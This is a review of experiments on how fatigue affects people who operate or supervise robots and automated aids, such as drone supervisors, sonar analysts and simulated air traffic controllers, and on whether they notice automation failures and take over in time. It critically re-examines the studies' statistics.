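The researchers wrote that the speed gain of 0.08 cm per second would mean 35 more polished plates over an eight-hour day with 90% of the time spent working, but the number is lower when calculated from their other figures.

Ninety per cent of eight hours is 25,920 seconds, in which an extra 0.08 cm per second adds about 2,070 cm of polishing. At the average speed of 1.43 cm per second, a 60-second trial covers about 86 cm and a 70-second trial about 100 cm, so the added polishing amounts to 21 to 24 extra plates. To reach 35 extra plates, the path on each plate would have to be only 59 cm long, which would take about 41 seconds to polish.

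By the same method, fatigue would mean about four fewer plates a day, out of roughly 400. Both estimates assume, without evidence, that effects measured over blocks of about 11 minutes would stay the same for a whole shift. The researchers also say the arm moved at 1 cm per second while the joystick was pressed, but the average speeds they report are all about 1.4, and they don't explain the difference. The comparison between conditions may still be sound, but the speeds are an unreliable basis for forecasting production.

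### Sonar analysts after a night without sleep

People who operate equipment through the night also suffer fatigue from lost sleep. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied this kind of fatigue in military personnel who search sonar images of the seabed for threats.

Unmanned vehicles collect the images, and an analyst scrolls through them afterwards. In the experiment, a computer aid drew a dashed circle around anything that might be the type of object the analyst was looking for. The analyst accepted or rejected each circle, then marked and classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This is a low level of automation because the aid pointed out possible objects but made no decisions. The analysts weren't controlling a vehicle at the time.

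The researchers analysed data from 36 people trained for this work, who stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine or nicotine. They searched images at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., shortly after midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. Each person worked without the aid in either the first or the second session and with it in the other three. The researchers combined the first two sessions into a baseline for alert operators.

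The researchers measured sleepiness on a nine-point scale, where 9 means fighting sleep, but they didn't measure workload. A wristband recorded each person's movement, and a mathematical model used this data to estimate their alertness. The alertness score fell from above 80 in the first two sessions to 58 before the last. A score below 70 indicates a high risk of errors due to fatigue.

| | Alert, no aid | Alert, with aid | After midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
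|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | about 4 | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Wrong circles accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

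The analysts found about four out of five targets in every session, and their false-alarm rate fell slightly during the night. They also worked faster as they became sleepier, perhaps because they had practised or because they wanted to finish.

The false-alarm rate looks worse than it is because it leaves out the harmless rocks that analysts passed over without recording anything. It compares wrong calls only with the times an analyst correctly labelled one of two other types of object or rejected a wrong circle. Even so, performance was steady but modest. On a measure that combines targets found with false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the analysts scored 0.58 at baseline with the aid and 0.61 in both night-time sessions.

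The experiment can't show whether the aid caused this stability, because no analysts worked without it when tired. When the analysts were alert, the aid hadn't helped them find more targets either. In an earlier experiment with a similar night awake, the same research group found that analysts without an aid also maintained their performance. Smith and colleagues therefore think expertise and practice are a more likely explanation. They had wanted to compare tired analysts with and without the aid, but the analysts were available only for a limited training period, which left no time for a second night.

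The analysts' confidence, however, became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. By the next morning, they were surer of their false alarms than they had been when alert, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. When one correct detection and one false alarm are picked at random, alert analysts with the aid were more confident about the correct one 75% of the time. By the last session this had dropped to 70%, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. The evidence for this drop is moderate, with the data about five times as likely if a change had occurred as if it hadn't.

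A drop of five percentage points matters even when the detection rate is stable, because commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. If a tired analyst reports a false alarm more confidently, a crew may go out to inspect a harmless object while a real threat goes unchecked. Operations staff who tracked only the number of targets found would miss the problem.

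Trust in the aid also fell, but the analysts kept accepting and rejecting its circles at about the same rates. Fatigue may have lowered their trust, but so may repeated contact with an aid that often circled the wrong things. The experiment can't separate these explanations because time awake and experience with the aid increased together. The researchers withheld how often the aid was right for security reasons, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the analysts trusted it too much or too little.

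The polishing robot steered the turns itself, and the student benefited whether or not they were thinking clearly, while the sonar aid gave the analyst another suggestion to judge. In the alert sessions, people with the aid took 14 minutes longer on average, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. A tired operator may well gain more from a robot that does part of the job than from one that offers advice, because advice still depends on the operator's judgement. The two experiments can't prove this, since they also differed in the task, the people and the cause of the fatigue.

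### Learning a task while short of sleep

Lost sleep may do more harm while people are learning to operate a system than after they have learned it. In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018), eight people who had never done the task used a keyboard to steer two small satellites across a two-metre square of laboratory floor. For up to two minutes, they had to keep the satellites from hitting each other, leaving the square or running into simulated debris.

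The researchers compared two displays. The basic version showed where the satellites and the debris were. The augmented version also showed where the satellites would be in three, six and nine seconds and gave a warning when one came too close to something. The operator had to make every avoidance manoeuvre with either version, so the experiment tested whether better information helps a tired operator, not whether more autonomy does.

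Participants were tested twice, once after three nights of nine hours in bed and once after nights when they were allowed only three and a half to four and a half hours. Some had the long nights first and others the short ones. They reported feeling much sleepier after the short nights. The researchers didn't measure workload.

Overall, neither short sleep nor the display had a significant effect on how long the satellites survived. In the first session, rested people and people short of sleep did about equally badly. In the second session, those who had been rested for the first improved even though they were now short of sleep, and their satellites survived for an average of 56 seconds. Those who had been short of sleep for the first session didn't improve once rested, and their satellites survived for an average of 43 seconds.

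Schneider and colleagues conclude that people need to be rested when they learn a complex task. They say the participants who slept well before the first session worked out a better strategy and could still apply it when tired. These participants also used more of the floor in the second session, 0.61 square metres against 0.29. The researchers had planned to count a smaller area as better performance, because moving uses fuel, but they then interpreted the larger area as a bolder way to avoid debris. That is reasonable, since they had told participants to put survival ahead of fuel, but they made this interpretation after seeing the results.

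The augmented display seemed to help only the group that had been rested first. That group judged more accurately which way the satellites were moving when they used it (p = 0.018), while the other group showed no significant benefit (p = 0.258). But a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differed, especially with so few people in each. Participants also avoided a collision for the full two minutes in only 12 of 184 trials, and with so few successes, it is hard to detect a difference between the two displays or between good and bad sleep.

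The polishing experiment offers some support for the idea about learning. Students who had their rested visit first were faster on both visits than those who began with the memory test (p = 0.04). The researchers thought that starting tired had a lasting effect. In both experiments, however, different people did each order, so a few naturally quick students in one group could produce the same result. Schneider and colleagues suggest a better test with two more groups, one rested for both sessions and one short of sleep for both.

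If the idea is right, employers have reason to introduce robot assistance when operators are rested, which would cost little. An operator who first uses a new assistance mode at the end of a run of night shifts might learn to use it badly and keep doing so after a good night's sleep. Training operators when they are rested would also make later tests of assistance fairer, because a tired operator who gains nothing from the robot may never have learned how to work with it.

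### Experiments without published results

The satellite pilot study drew on a grant for a more ambitious project on robots that act alone under supervision. *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue*, from the robotics company TRACLabs, describes a simulated planetary mission in which people supervised Robonaut 2, NASA's humanoid robot, both when rested and when deprived of sleep. TRACLabs worked on it with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and San José State University. The team studied fatigue because astronauts on the International Space Station often report trouble sleeping, and flight controllers work irregular hours to fit in with partners in other countries.

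The team also wanted to develop automation that would adapt to counter the effects of lost sleep, and to find out whether tired supervisors trusted it and used it appropriately. *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors on Automation*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the trial as complete, with 22 healthy volunteers who had a background in engineering or programming. The record gives no results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any elsewhere.

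The results would be valuable even if they were disappointing, because the trial combined real sleep loss with a robot that needed supervision. They would need careful interpretation, though, because all 22 volunteers were in a single group that went without sleep. If they were all tested rested first and tired later, practice could hide some of the harm from sleep loss, as it may have done for the sonar analysts.

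Another team raised the question most directly at a computing conference in 2023. They planned to examine people working inside and outside human-robot teams at different levels of fatigue and risk, and to determine how far increasing autonomy could reduce the effects of fatigue. The abstract gives these aims but no findings.

To find out whether robot assistance helps tired operators, researchers would have to test both rested and tired people with less and more robot autonomy, as the polishing team did. They would also need a task on which fatigue reduces speed by more than 1%. Otherwise, offsetting fatigue completely would barely change the operators' speed.

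## Does supervising autonomous robots cause fatigue?

Supervising robots for hours probably causes fatigue, mainly passive fatigue. In the largest experiment described here, 131 students oversaw four simulated drones for two hours and finished far less engaged than they had started, although they rated the workload as low. The effect on performance is harder to predict. In one experiment, supervisors missed more within half an hour, while in another, some people did very well for four hours despite spending much of the time talking or on their phones.

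None of these experiments compared supervision with hands-on control of the same vehicles, so they can show that supervising for a long time tires people, but not that it tires them more than hands-on control would. The experiments date from 2010 to 2020 and used simulated vehicles.

### Why watching a robot could be tiring

The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues developed a leading version of the overload theory of the vigilance decrement. A supervisor has to keep examining the screen because a fault could appear at any moment, and without a break this effort uses up attention faster than it recovers. Once too little attention is left, the supervisor starts to miss faults, especially those that are hard to see.

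According to the underload theory, a supervisor whose robot rarely needs help sees little sign that paying attention makes a difference, and saves effort by settling for a lower standard of work. Late in the watch, the supervisor could still spot a fault but is no longer trying hard enough.

The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| | Attention runs out | Supervisor disengages |
|---|---|---|
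| Reported workload | High | Low |
| Distress | Rises | Changes little |
| Effect of more events | Faster decline | Slower decline |
| What restores performance | Rest | A reward, a change of task or the end in sight |
| Reliance on a decision aid | No clear change over time | Rises, because accepting advice is easier than checking it |

Earlier research supports both accounts. In a meta-analysis, See and colleagues (1995) found that people's ability to pick out signals declined more on harder tasks, which is what we would expect if attention runs out. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes an ultrasound study in which blood flow in the brain slowed steadily while people performed vigilance tasks. But blood flow might also slow when people stop trying, so this result doesn't show which account is right.

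Experiments with simulated drones suggest that people's attention declines because they disengage. Gunn and colleagues found that people detected fewer threat warnings as a half-hour session went on. Parsons and colleagues then let participants use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. If attention simply ran out with use, the decline should have been at least as large, because participants had more to do.

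### Two hours with four drones

In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) studied passive fatigue in a longer mission. The team published results from this experiment more than once, including in a doctoral thesis, but all of the results come from the same 131 participants.

The drones followed their routes automatically, and the student had to respond to something about twice a minute. The two most important jobs involved checking images from the drones. The easier job was to count green diamonds among other green shapes. The harder one was to tell enemy tanks from friendly tanks, which differed slightly in size and gun length, and then authorise or refuse a strike. There were 60 images of each kind. A computer aid recommended an answer for every image, and the student had 30 seconds to confirm or change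 it for the diamonds and 20 seconds for the tanks.

The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Earlier research had found that an aid that was right less than 70% of the time was worse than no aid, so the researchers chose one value above that threshold and one below it.

The researchers measured fatigue as well as workload, using Matthews's measure of task engagement, on which a low score means fatigue. Engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large change, while distress stayed about the same. Workload on NASA-TLX averaged only 40 out of 100 with the unreliable aid and 32 with the reliable one. The reliable aid made the work less demanding, but the researchers didn't report that it protected people from losing engagement.

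Supervision may not account for all of the fall in engagement. Students gave their first ratings before an hour of training and their second after the mission, about three hours later. Some of their initial enthusiasm may have worn off during the training.

Accuracy on the tank images changed in an unusual way. The table compares each 15-minute period with the first, using standardised effect sizes. A value of −0.2 is a small fall, −0.5 a medium one and −0.8 a large one.

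| Minutes into the mission | Unreliable aid | Reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30 to 45 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 45 to 60 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60 to 75 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
| 75 to 90 | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90 to 105 | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105 to 120 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

All drops of 0.47 or more were statistically significant. With the unreliable aid, accuracy held steady for 45 minutes, stayed below its starting level for the next hour and then recovered completely. With the reliable aid, the main drop in accuracy lasted half an hour. The students also let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes.

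These figures are imprecise because each student saw only seven to nine tank images in a quarter of an hour, so one mistake changed a score by about 12 percentage points. The aid's accuracy also varied somewhat between periods. On the diamond images, both groups did worse in the second and fourth periods than in the third, which may have had more to do with the images or the aid in those periods than with the students' attention. Over the second hour, accuracy on the diamonds held up well with the reliable aid and fell modestly with the unreliable one.

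Neither account of fatigue fits all of these results. The fall was larger on the harder task and with the worse aid, as one would expect if attention runs out. But the workload was low, distress didn't rise, and the decline started later than the usual 20 to 30 minutes. The recovery at the end is especially hard to explain by depletion alone, because nobody had rested. The students probably made a last effort because they could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes.

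The researchers suggest that both depletion and motivation played a part. Even light work may have slowly used up attention, until after about an hour too little was left for the tank images. Falling motivation may then have made the shortage worse, and the prospect of finishing may have made up for it. This explanation fits the data but would be hard to disprove, since an early decline could be attributed to depletion and any recovery to motivation. A clearer test would be to offer some supervisors an unexpected bonus halfway through a watch and others a short rest. If the bonus restored accuracy as well as the rest did, lost motivation would be the likelier cause.

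Participants who reported more distress at the end had left more images unanswered in the second hour, although missing images may have caused the distress. Personality traits such as conscientiousness didn't predict accuracy or missed images, so the experiment doesn't support choosing supervisors by personality test.

### Supervisors relied on the aid less as time went on

People often assume that tired operators rely more on automation because it saves effort. Neubauer and colleagues found some evidence for this in driving simulators, where fatigued drivers were more likely to switch automation on. The drone researchers therefore expected students to accept more of the aid's recommendations as the mission went on.

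Wohleber and colleagues report that reliance fell over time with both aids, but less with the reliable one. It clearly fell for the difficult tank images but showed no clear trend for the diamond images. At first, students accepted recommendations more often than the aid was right, but by the end they accepted them less often than it was right.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. If tired supervisors approve whatever the computer recommends, an employer might add a second check or make approval slower. If they stop consulting the computer, those measures would add work without getting them to use its advice again. The researchers instead propose making recommendations more noticeable and training people to use them. A student who accepted every recommendation from the reliable aid would have been right 86.7% of the time with almost no effort.

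The researchers suggest that tired students saw checking the aid as one more task, so they stopped doing it to save effort. A driver who switches on automation no longer has to steer, but a supervisor with a decision aid still has to look at the image and must also judge the recommendation.

Learning is another possible explanation, as it was for the sonar analysts' falling trust in their aid. Students had good reason to trust the aid less as they saw it make more mistakes, particularly when it was wrong 40% of the time. They had used it during training, but they saw many more examples over the two hours.

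Part of the fall could also come from the way the researchers measured reliance. They counted how often the student's answer matched the recommendation, and two answers can match by coincidence. If a student ignores the aid, and the two make their mistakes independently, the expected agreement on a choice between two options is

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r),

where a is the student's accuracy and r is the aid's. With the reliable aid, a student who is right 80% of the time agrees with it 0.8 × 0.867 + 0.2 × 0.133 = 72% of the time. If the student's accuracy falls to 60%, agreement drops to 57%, although the student was ignoring the aid all along. With the unreliable aid, the same loss of accuracy lowers agreement only from 56% to 52%. This effect alone would make reliance fall faster with the better aid. The students' reliance fell faster with the worse one, so they probably did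 change how they used it.

It is less certain that fatigue caused the change, because students who finished less engaged were as likely as the others to follow the aid in the second hour. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a long, dull watch always leads people to approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that fatigue makes them ignore it. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which used the same simulator for a much more demanding mission, overloaded students also tended to use the automation too little.

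### Soldiers on a quiet watch and a busy one

If supervisors tire because too little happens, more events should keep them alert. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) compared a quiet watch with a busy one in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*. The participants were 22 soldiers, not specifically drone operators. They had slept at least six hours and gone without caffeine.

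The soldiers sat in a drone simulator and watched a map on a tablet. They pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. What the researchers called a four-hour mission was two two-hour parts separated by a 15-minute break. The quiet part had four events a minute and the busy part had 19. Half of the soldiers were meant to start with the quiet part and half with the busy part. The longest continuous watch was therefore two hours, no longer than in the drone experiment with the students.

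On the quiet watch, accuracy averaged about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and 80% after that. On the busy watch, it averaged about 91% and didn't change significantly. The disengagement account predicts this pattern. If each event used up attention, accuracy should have fallen more on the busy watch.

The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest. When the researchers analysed the quiet and busy watches together, they found no significant effects on accuracy. They then tested each watch separately and found a decline in accuracy only on the quiet one, right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). That doesn't establish that the two watches differed. In a second session on another day, the soldiers' accuracy also fell over time on the busy watch (p = 0.047).

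A soldier can be more accurate and still make more mistakes when there are more events. At four events a minute, a soldier with 80% accuracy gets about 12 of 60 wrong in 15 minutes. At 19 events a minute, a soldier with 91% accuracy gets about 26 of 285 wrong in the same time. Adding events might keep a supervisor alert, but if those events are real threats, the supervisor will still get more of them wrong.

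Reactions also slowed. Averaged over both watches, responses took 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes, 1.21 in the second and 1.28 in the third, then levelled off. From this, the researchers conclude that performance declines after 15 minutes and plateaus by 45 minutes under both workloads. They also write that the soldiers reacted more slowly on the quiet watch, but their printed averages show the reverse, so it isn't clear which watch had the slower reactions.

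Kelley and colleagues measured workload and performance but not fatigue. The soldiers rated the quiet watch at about 40 on NASA-TLX and the busy one at only 47, although the busy watch had nearly five times as many events. The researchers also asked for a quick workload rating every two minutes, but most soldiers gave the same answer throughout. They may have stopped thinking about the question, and the sound that prompted each rating may have interrupted the monotony that the researchers wanted to study.

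In the second session, the researchers tried two ways to keep people alert. One group also had to keep a simulated drone camera pointed at a target. Another wore a visor that shone blue-green light at them for five minutes before the mission and again during the break. A third group had neither. Delays during the COVID-19 pandemic left only ten people in one group and five in each of the others. Accuracy seemed to change differently across the groups during the quiet watch, but no individual comparison was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that either method works, though it was too small to rule out an effect.

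### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart's experiment at MIT was longer and gave participants much less to do. They supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. A planning program scheduled the vehicles, and participants chose areas to search, identified targets and approved strikes. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Only four targets appeared in four hours, one at the start of each hour, and the computer prompted participants for a decision about the schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

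Hart tested 39 people in groups of three and obtained complete data from 30 of them, aged 19 to 32. Each group sat together in a mock control room, but its members worked on separate missions. They had snacks, books, phones and a second screen with internet access, and could talk to one another. Each participant received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

The mission required operators to act for only 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4% of it, or about 27 minutes. Most of this was work they chose to do, such as ordering extra searches or revising the schedule without a prompt from the computer. Operators who received a request every ten minutes were no busier than those who received one every half hour.

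People who did more extra work were quicker to find and destroy targets, but their vehicles spent less time tracking the targets, apparently because the interruptions interfered with the planning program. Making work for oneself may help against boredom, but it can also disrupt automation that was working well on its own.

Hart used video recordings to track people's attention. On average, they concentrated on the mission for 34% of the time, combined it with something else for 22% and ignored it for 44%. Concentration fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. This suggests people disengaged, but Hart didn't ask how tired they were. Someone who read a book during the mission may have been bored without being fatigued.

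Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) appear to describe the same experiment in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They report that people generally reacted faster to events over the four hours, even though their concentration declined. Practice could explain this, but people could clearly spend less time watching the screen without responding more slowly.

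The two best performers behaved differently. The winner, a 19-year-old student in a silent room, concentrated on the mission for 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument, but he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour and scored almost as well. The third member of his group took part in the same argument and looked at a laptop when he looked at his mission, but she wasn't among the top performers. The eight best performers ignored the mission for 41% of the time on average, close to the 44% average for all participants.

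The results support Hart's conclusion that long periods of low workload don't necessarily harm performance. The thesis also makes a stronger claim about the Yerkes–Dodson curve, on which performance is best at a moderate workload and falls off on both sides. It claims that the curve fails at low workload. The results don't support this, because testing it required groups with different workloads and all three groups made themselves about equally busy. Hart acknowledges when discussing the results that the design could neither confirm nor reject the curve.

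Hart also compared the participants with people who had done a busier version of the mission. More than a third of those on the quiet mission destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had done on the busy one. But the quiet mission had two hostile targets in four hours, compared with five in ten minutes on the busy one. Five people on the quiet mission destroyed none. Low workload produced both the best and the worst scores, so an average would hide how badly some people did.

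The runner-up's habit suggested that regular reminders might help others. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine MIT students each did one four-hour mission with a doorbell-like chime and one without. The chime sounded at a varying rate to encourage them to move their attention back and forth. It made no significant difference to their scores or attention, and some found it confusing because it sounded when they were already paying attention.

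The students in this experiment ignored the mission for only 12% of the time, so the chime had little room to improve their attention. The most distracted student looked at the mission more when the chimes were more frequent. His score was above the group's average for the condition with the chime and below its average for the condition without it, but his own score was lower with the chime. He did the session with the chime first, so practice may have helped him in the second. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts might suit people who are easily distracted, but one student's mixed results are weak evidence for this.

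### How long can the robot wait for attention?

The performance results differ largely because some tasks could wait longer than others. In the MIT experiment, Hart's runner-up looked back at his screen about every 86 seconds. That delay hardly matters when a target stays on the map for an hour or more. In the student drone experiment, the tank images expired after 20 seconds, so someone who took only brief, evenly spaced looks every 86 seconds would catch about 23% of them (20 ÷ 86).

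In the student and soldier experiments, researchers compared accuracy early and late in the watch, which can reveal a decline. Hart mostly scored the mission as a whole, so a good total could include a poor last hour. With only four targets, there were also few chances to see whether a lapse of attention mattered.

Motivation probably played a part too. Hart's participants were competing for a prize, while the students with the drones received course credit. But the prize can't explain everything, because Mkrtchyan and colleagues offered the same one and their students were much less distracted than Hart's. Mkrtchyan's students also earned more per session, wore headphones and were less prone to boredom than average, any of which could have helped them stay on task.

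Hart let people choose how to cope. Some concentrated, some gave themselves more work and some held a conversation during the mission. This is closer to a real control room than a laboratory task that allows no other activity, but it also makes the results depend on who is in the room, because a talkative colleague helped one person stay alert and may have distracted another.

An employer planning a long watch could first find out how quickly a problem becomes serious. If a robot can safely wait several minutes, letting the supervisor read or talk between regular checks may do less harm than requiring constant attention. If a problem needs a response within seconds, even the first half hour of a quiet watch may be too long for one person. Kelley and colleagues suggest having operators switch tasks at set intervals, though they didn't test this. They also note that drone operators often work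 eight-hour shifts, twice as long as the longest session in any of these experiments.

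## Can a supervisor notice a robot's failure and take over in time?

Supervisors often take over in time, but they can be slower when the automation has been doing more of the work. In a simulated air traffic control task, students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with its failures than students with less, though they didn't miss significantly more of them. The experiment also linked fatigue to missed failures. The most similar experiment with a robot didn't measure fatigue, so most of the evidence that tired supervisors take over badly from robots comes from other kinds of work.

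### From failure to recovery

Suppose a robot exploring a mine starts sliding down a steep slope towards a flooded shaft, which it will reach in 60 seconds. The supervisor has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide whether to step in and then send the right command. If these steps take 20, 15, 10 and 5 seconds, the robot stops with 10 seconds to spare. If noticing takes 40 seconds instead, the total is 70 and the robot is lost, even if the supervisor makes no mistakes in the other steps.

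Fatigue is most likely to delay noticing a failure, because attention tends to decline over a long watch. Misplaced trust can also delay it, because a supervisor who expects no trouble looks at the robot less often. A supervisor with low situation awareness may look at the robot and still miss the failure because they have lost track of where it was supposed to go.

Some failures are also harder to spot than others. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied drivers whose automated steering failed. Response times depended on the severity of the failure and the driver's mental load. Their model predicts that unsafe outcomes would be common in plausible failures. The experiment doesn't show what effect fatigue would have, because mental load is not the same as fatigue.

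Diagnosis means working back from what the robot did wrong to the reason. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example in which the fault is an overexposed camera. This fault causes an error: the robot doesn't detect a white glue bottle. The supervisor sees only the resulting failure, which is that the robot leaves the bottle out when it reports which objects it knows about.

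Situation awareness probably matters most for noticing a failure and taking over in time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. It also cites Carmody and Gluckman's finding that more automation greatly reduced understanding during complex tasks. A tired supervisor might also settle for the first explanation that comes to mind.

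The decision to step in depends heavily on trust. Supervisors may keep waiting for a robot to free itself if they trust it too much, or interrupt it when it is doing well if they trust it too little. Fatigue could also distort this judgement. The sonar analysts whom Smith and colleagues kept awake overnight became more confident in their false alarms, and a similarly overconfident supervisor might take over unnecessarily.

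Trust matters less once the supervisor has decided to act. Fatigue can still cause a slip at the controls, and a supervisor who has misjudged the robot's position can send it the wrong way. Workload may also jump when the supervisor takes back control.

Experimenters usually record only the total time from failure to response. A slow response may therefore mean that the supervisor wasn't looking, or that they saw the problem at once and sensibly gave the robot a chance to solve it.

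### Watching a robot get stuck

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, compared how 27 people with different amounts of experience supervised the same simulated tracked robot. The researchers, mainly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave it the autonomy software that the agency had used in a competition for robots that explore underground.

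Participants watched the robot explore four tunnel systems, with a map, camera pictures and status messages on the screen. They could help it once in each tunnel system by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened, at which point the simulation stopped.

Each recording contained a planned failure. In three, the robot got stuck, and in the fourth it failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. The researchers measured each person's timing relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at the planned location for 10 seconds.

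The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five with a lot of experience, who waited until closer to the planned failure. The more experienced participants' delay was partly deliberate. One person with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

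The evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears from the p-values of 0.0016 and 0.0028. Each person supervised four runs, but the reported statistics are consistent with an analysis that treated all 108 runs as independent. Four early interventions by one impatient person are weaker evidence about novices than one early intervention by each of four people. The researchers also sorted people into groups after the study, based on self-reported experience.

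Jiang and colleagues tested whether the interventions helped by continuing the simulation from each waypoint and measuring how much more of the tunnels the robot explored. The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced people than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with no help. In one run, many novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger, so responding early did little to help them.

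Novices were still about as confident as the experienced group, at 7.0 and 6.8 on a ten-point scale, while intermediates averaged 4.2. These ratings came from just 19 people because the others didn't answer the question. A company that let the most confident person take over wouldn't necessarily be choosing the most skilled.

The hardest failure to recognise was a poor choice of route, rather than the robot getting stuck. Late in one run, the robot reached a junction and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. In that run, the robot explored more when nobody intervened.

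Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to spot problems. The reported test result implies that 16 or 17 of the 27 chose this option. The researchers write that the preference was especially strong among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise, so the experiment doesn't establish that novices liked the idea more.

A robot that asks for help could alert a tired supervisor to a failure, but only if the robot has detected the problem itself. The robot that turned into the explored tunnel was moving normally and would have had no reason to ask. Participants never tried a robot that asked for help, so their answers don't show whether such requests would make takeovers faster or better.

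Jiang and colleagues did not measure fatigue or workload. Participants knew that the robot might need them and watched only four recordings, which is different from waiting through a quiet shift. They also never saw the result of their waypoint, so they had little chance to learn from a bad one.

### Taking over from air traffic automation

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, did measure fatigue, but in simulated air traffic control. The 204 student participants accepted aircraft into an area, handed them off as they left and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

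For 102 of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other 102, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge each one and act if necessary. Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour scenarios. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed six, which the student had to find and resolve without help.

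The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum horizontal distance. However, they still usually resolved these conflicts in time, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many they resolved (p = 0.14).

Fatigue didn't differ between the groups, although the researchers had expected more automation to lower it. Workload was somewhat lower with more automation, but not significantly (p = 0.08). More automation therefore slowed takeovers without clearly making the work easier or less tiring.

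Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each automation failure, the researchers averaged the student's last two ratings before it and compared the result with the student's average for the whole session. The table shows how a rating one point above the session average changed the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed. "None" means no significant effect.

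| One point above the student's own average | All students | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | odds divided by 1.75 | divided by 2.02 | divided by 1.51 |
| Fatigue | odds divided by 1.40 | divided by 1.71 | none |
| Trust | odds multiplied by 1.36 | multiplied by 1.54 | none |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A student who normally resolves 80% of the conflicts that the automation misses has odds of 4 to 1. If that student were one point more fatigued than usual, the odds would be divided by 1.40, giving about 2.9 to 1, or a success rate of 74%. The student would fail to resolve about six more of every hundred missed conflicts. Students who were more tired than others also did worse, but the difference was smaller, with the odds divided by 1.13 for each point.

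Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the amount of automation changed the effects of the ratings and found no evidence that it did. The result for all students is therefore a safer guide than the separate columns, which seem to show that fatigue mattered only with less automation.

The ratings came before the failures, so missing a conflict can't have caused the fatigue rating attached to it. But the researchers didn't tire some students and rest others. Fatigue probably rose through the session, which lasted nearly four hours including training, and boredom may have risen with it. The analysis had no term for time, so it can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of anything else that changed during the session.

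Longer questionnaires supported the quick ratings of workload, trust and engagement, but the researchers don't report the same support for the fatigue rating. They ran 24 tests of how the four ratings predicted success and speed across all students. Four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so some of the links are probably real.

### Two earlier findings that did not return

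The same four researchers had already tested 102 students with the more automated version in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024). Students who were generally less tired than others responded 5.24 seconds faster for each point that their fatigue rose above their own average. Responses slowed by 9.79 seconds for each point that trust rose, particularly among students whose trust was already high. The researchers did not find either result again in 2025.

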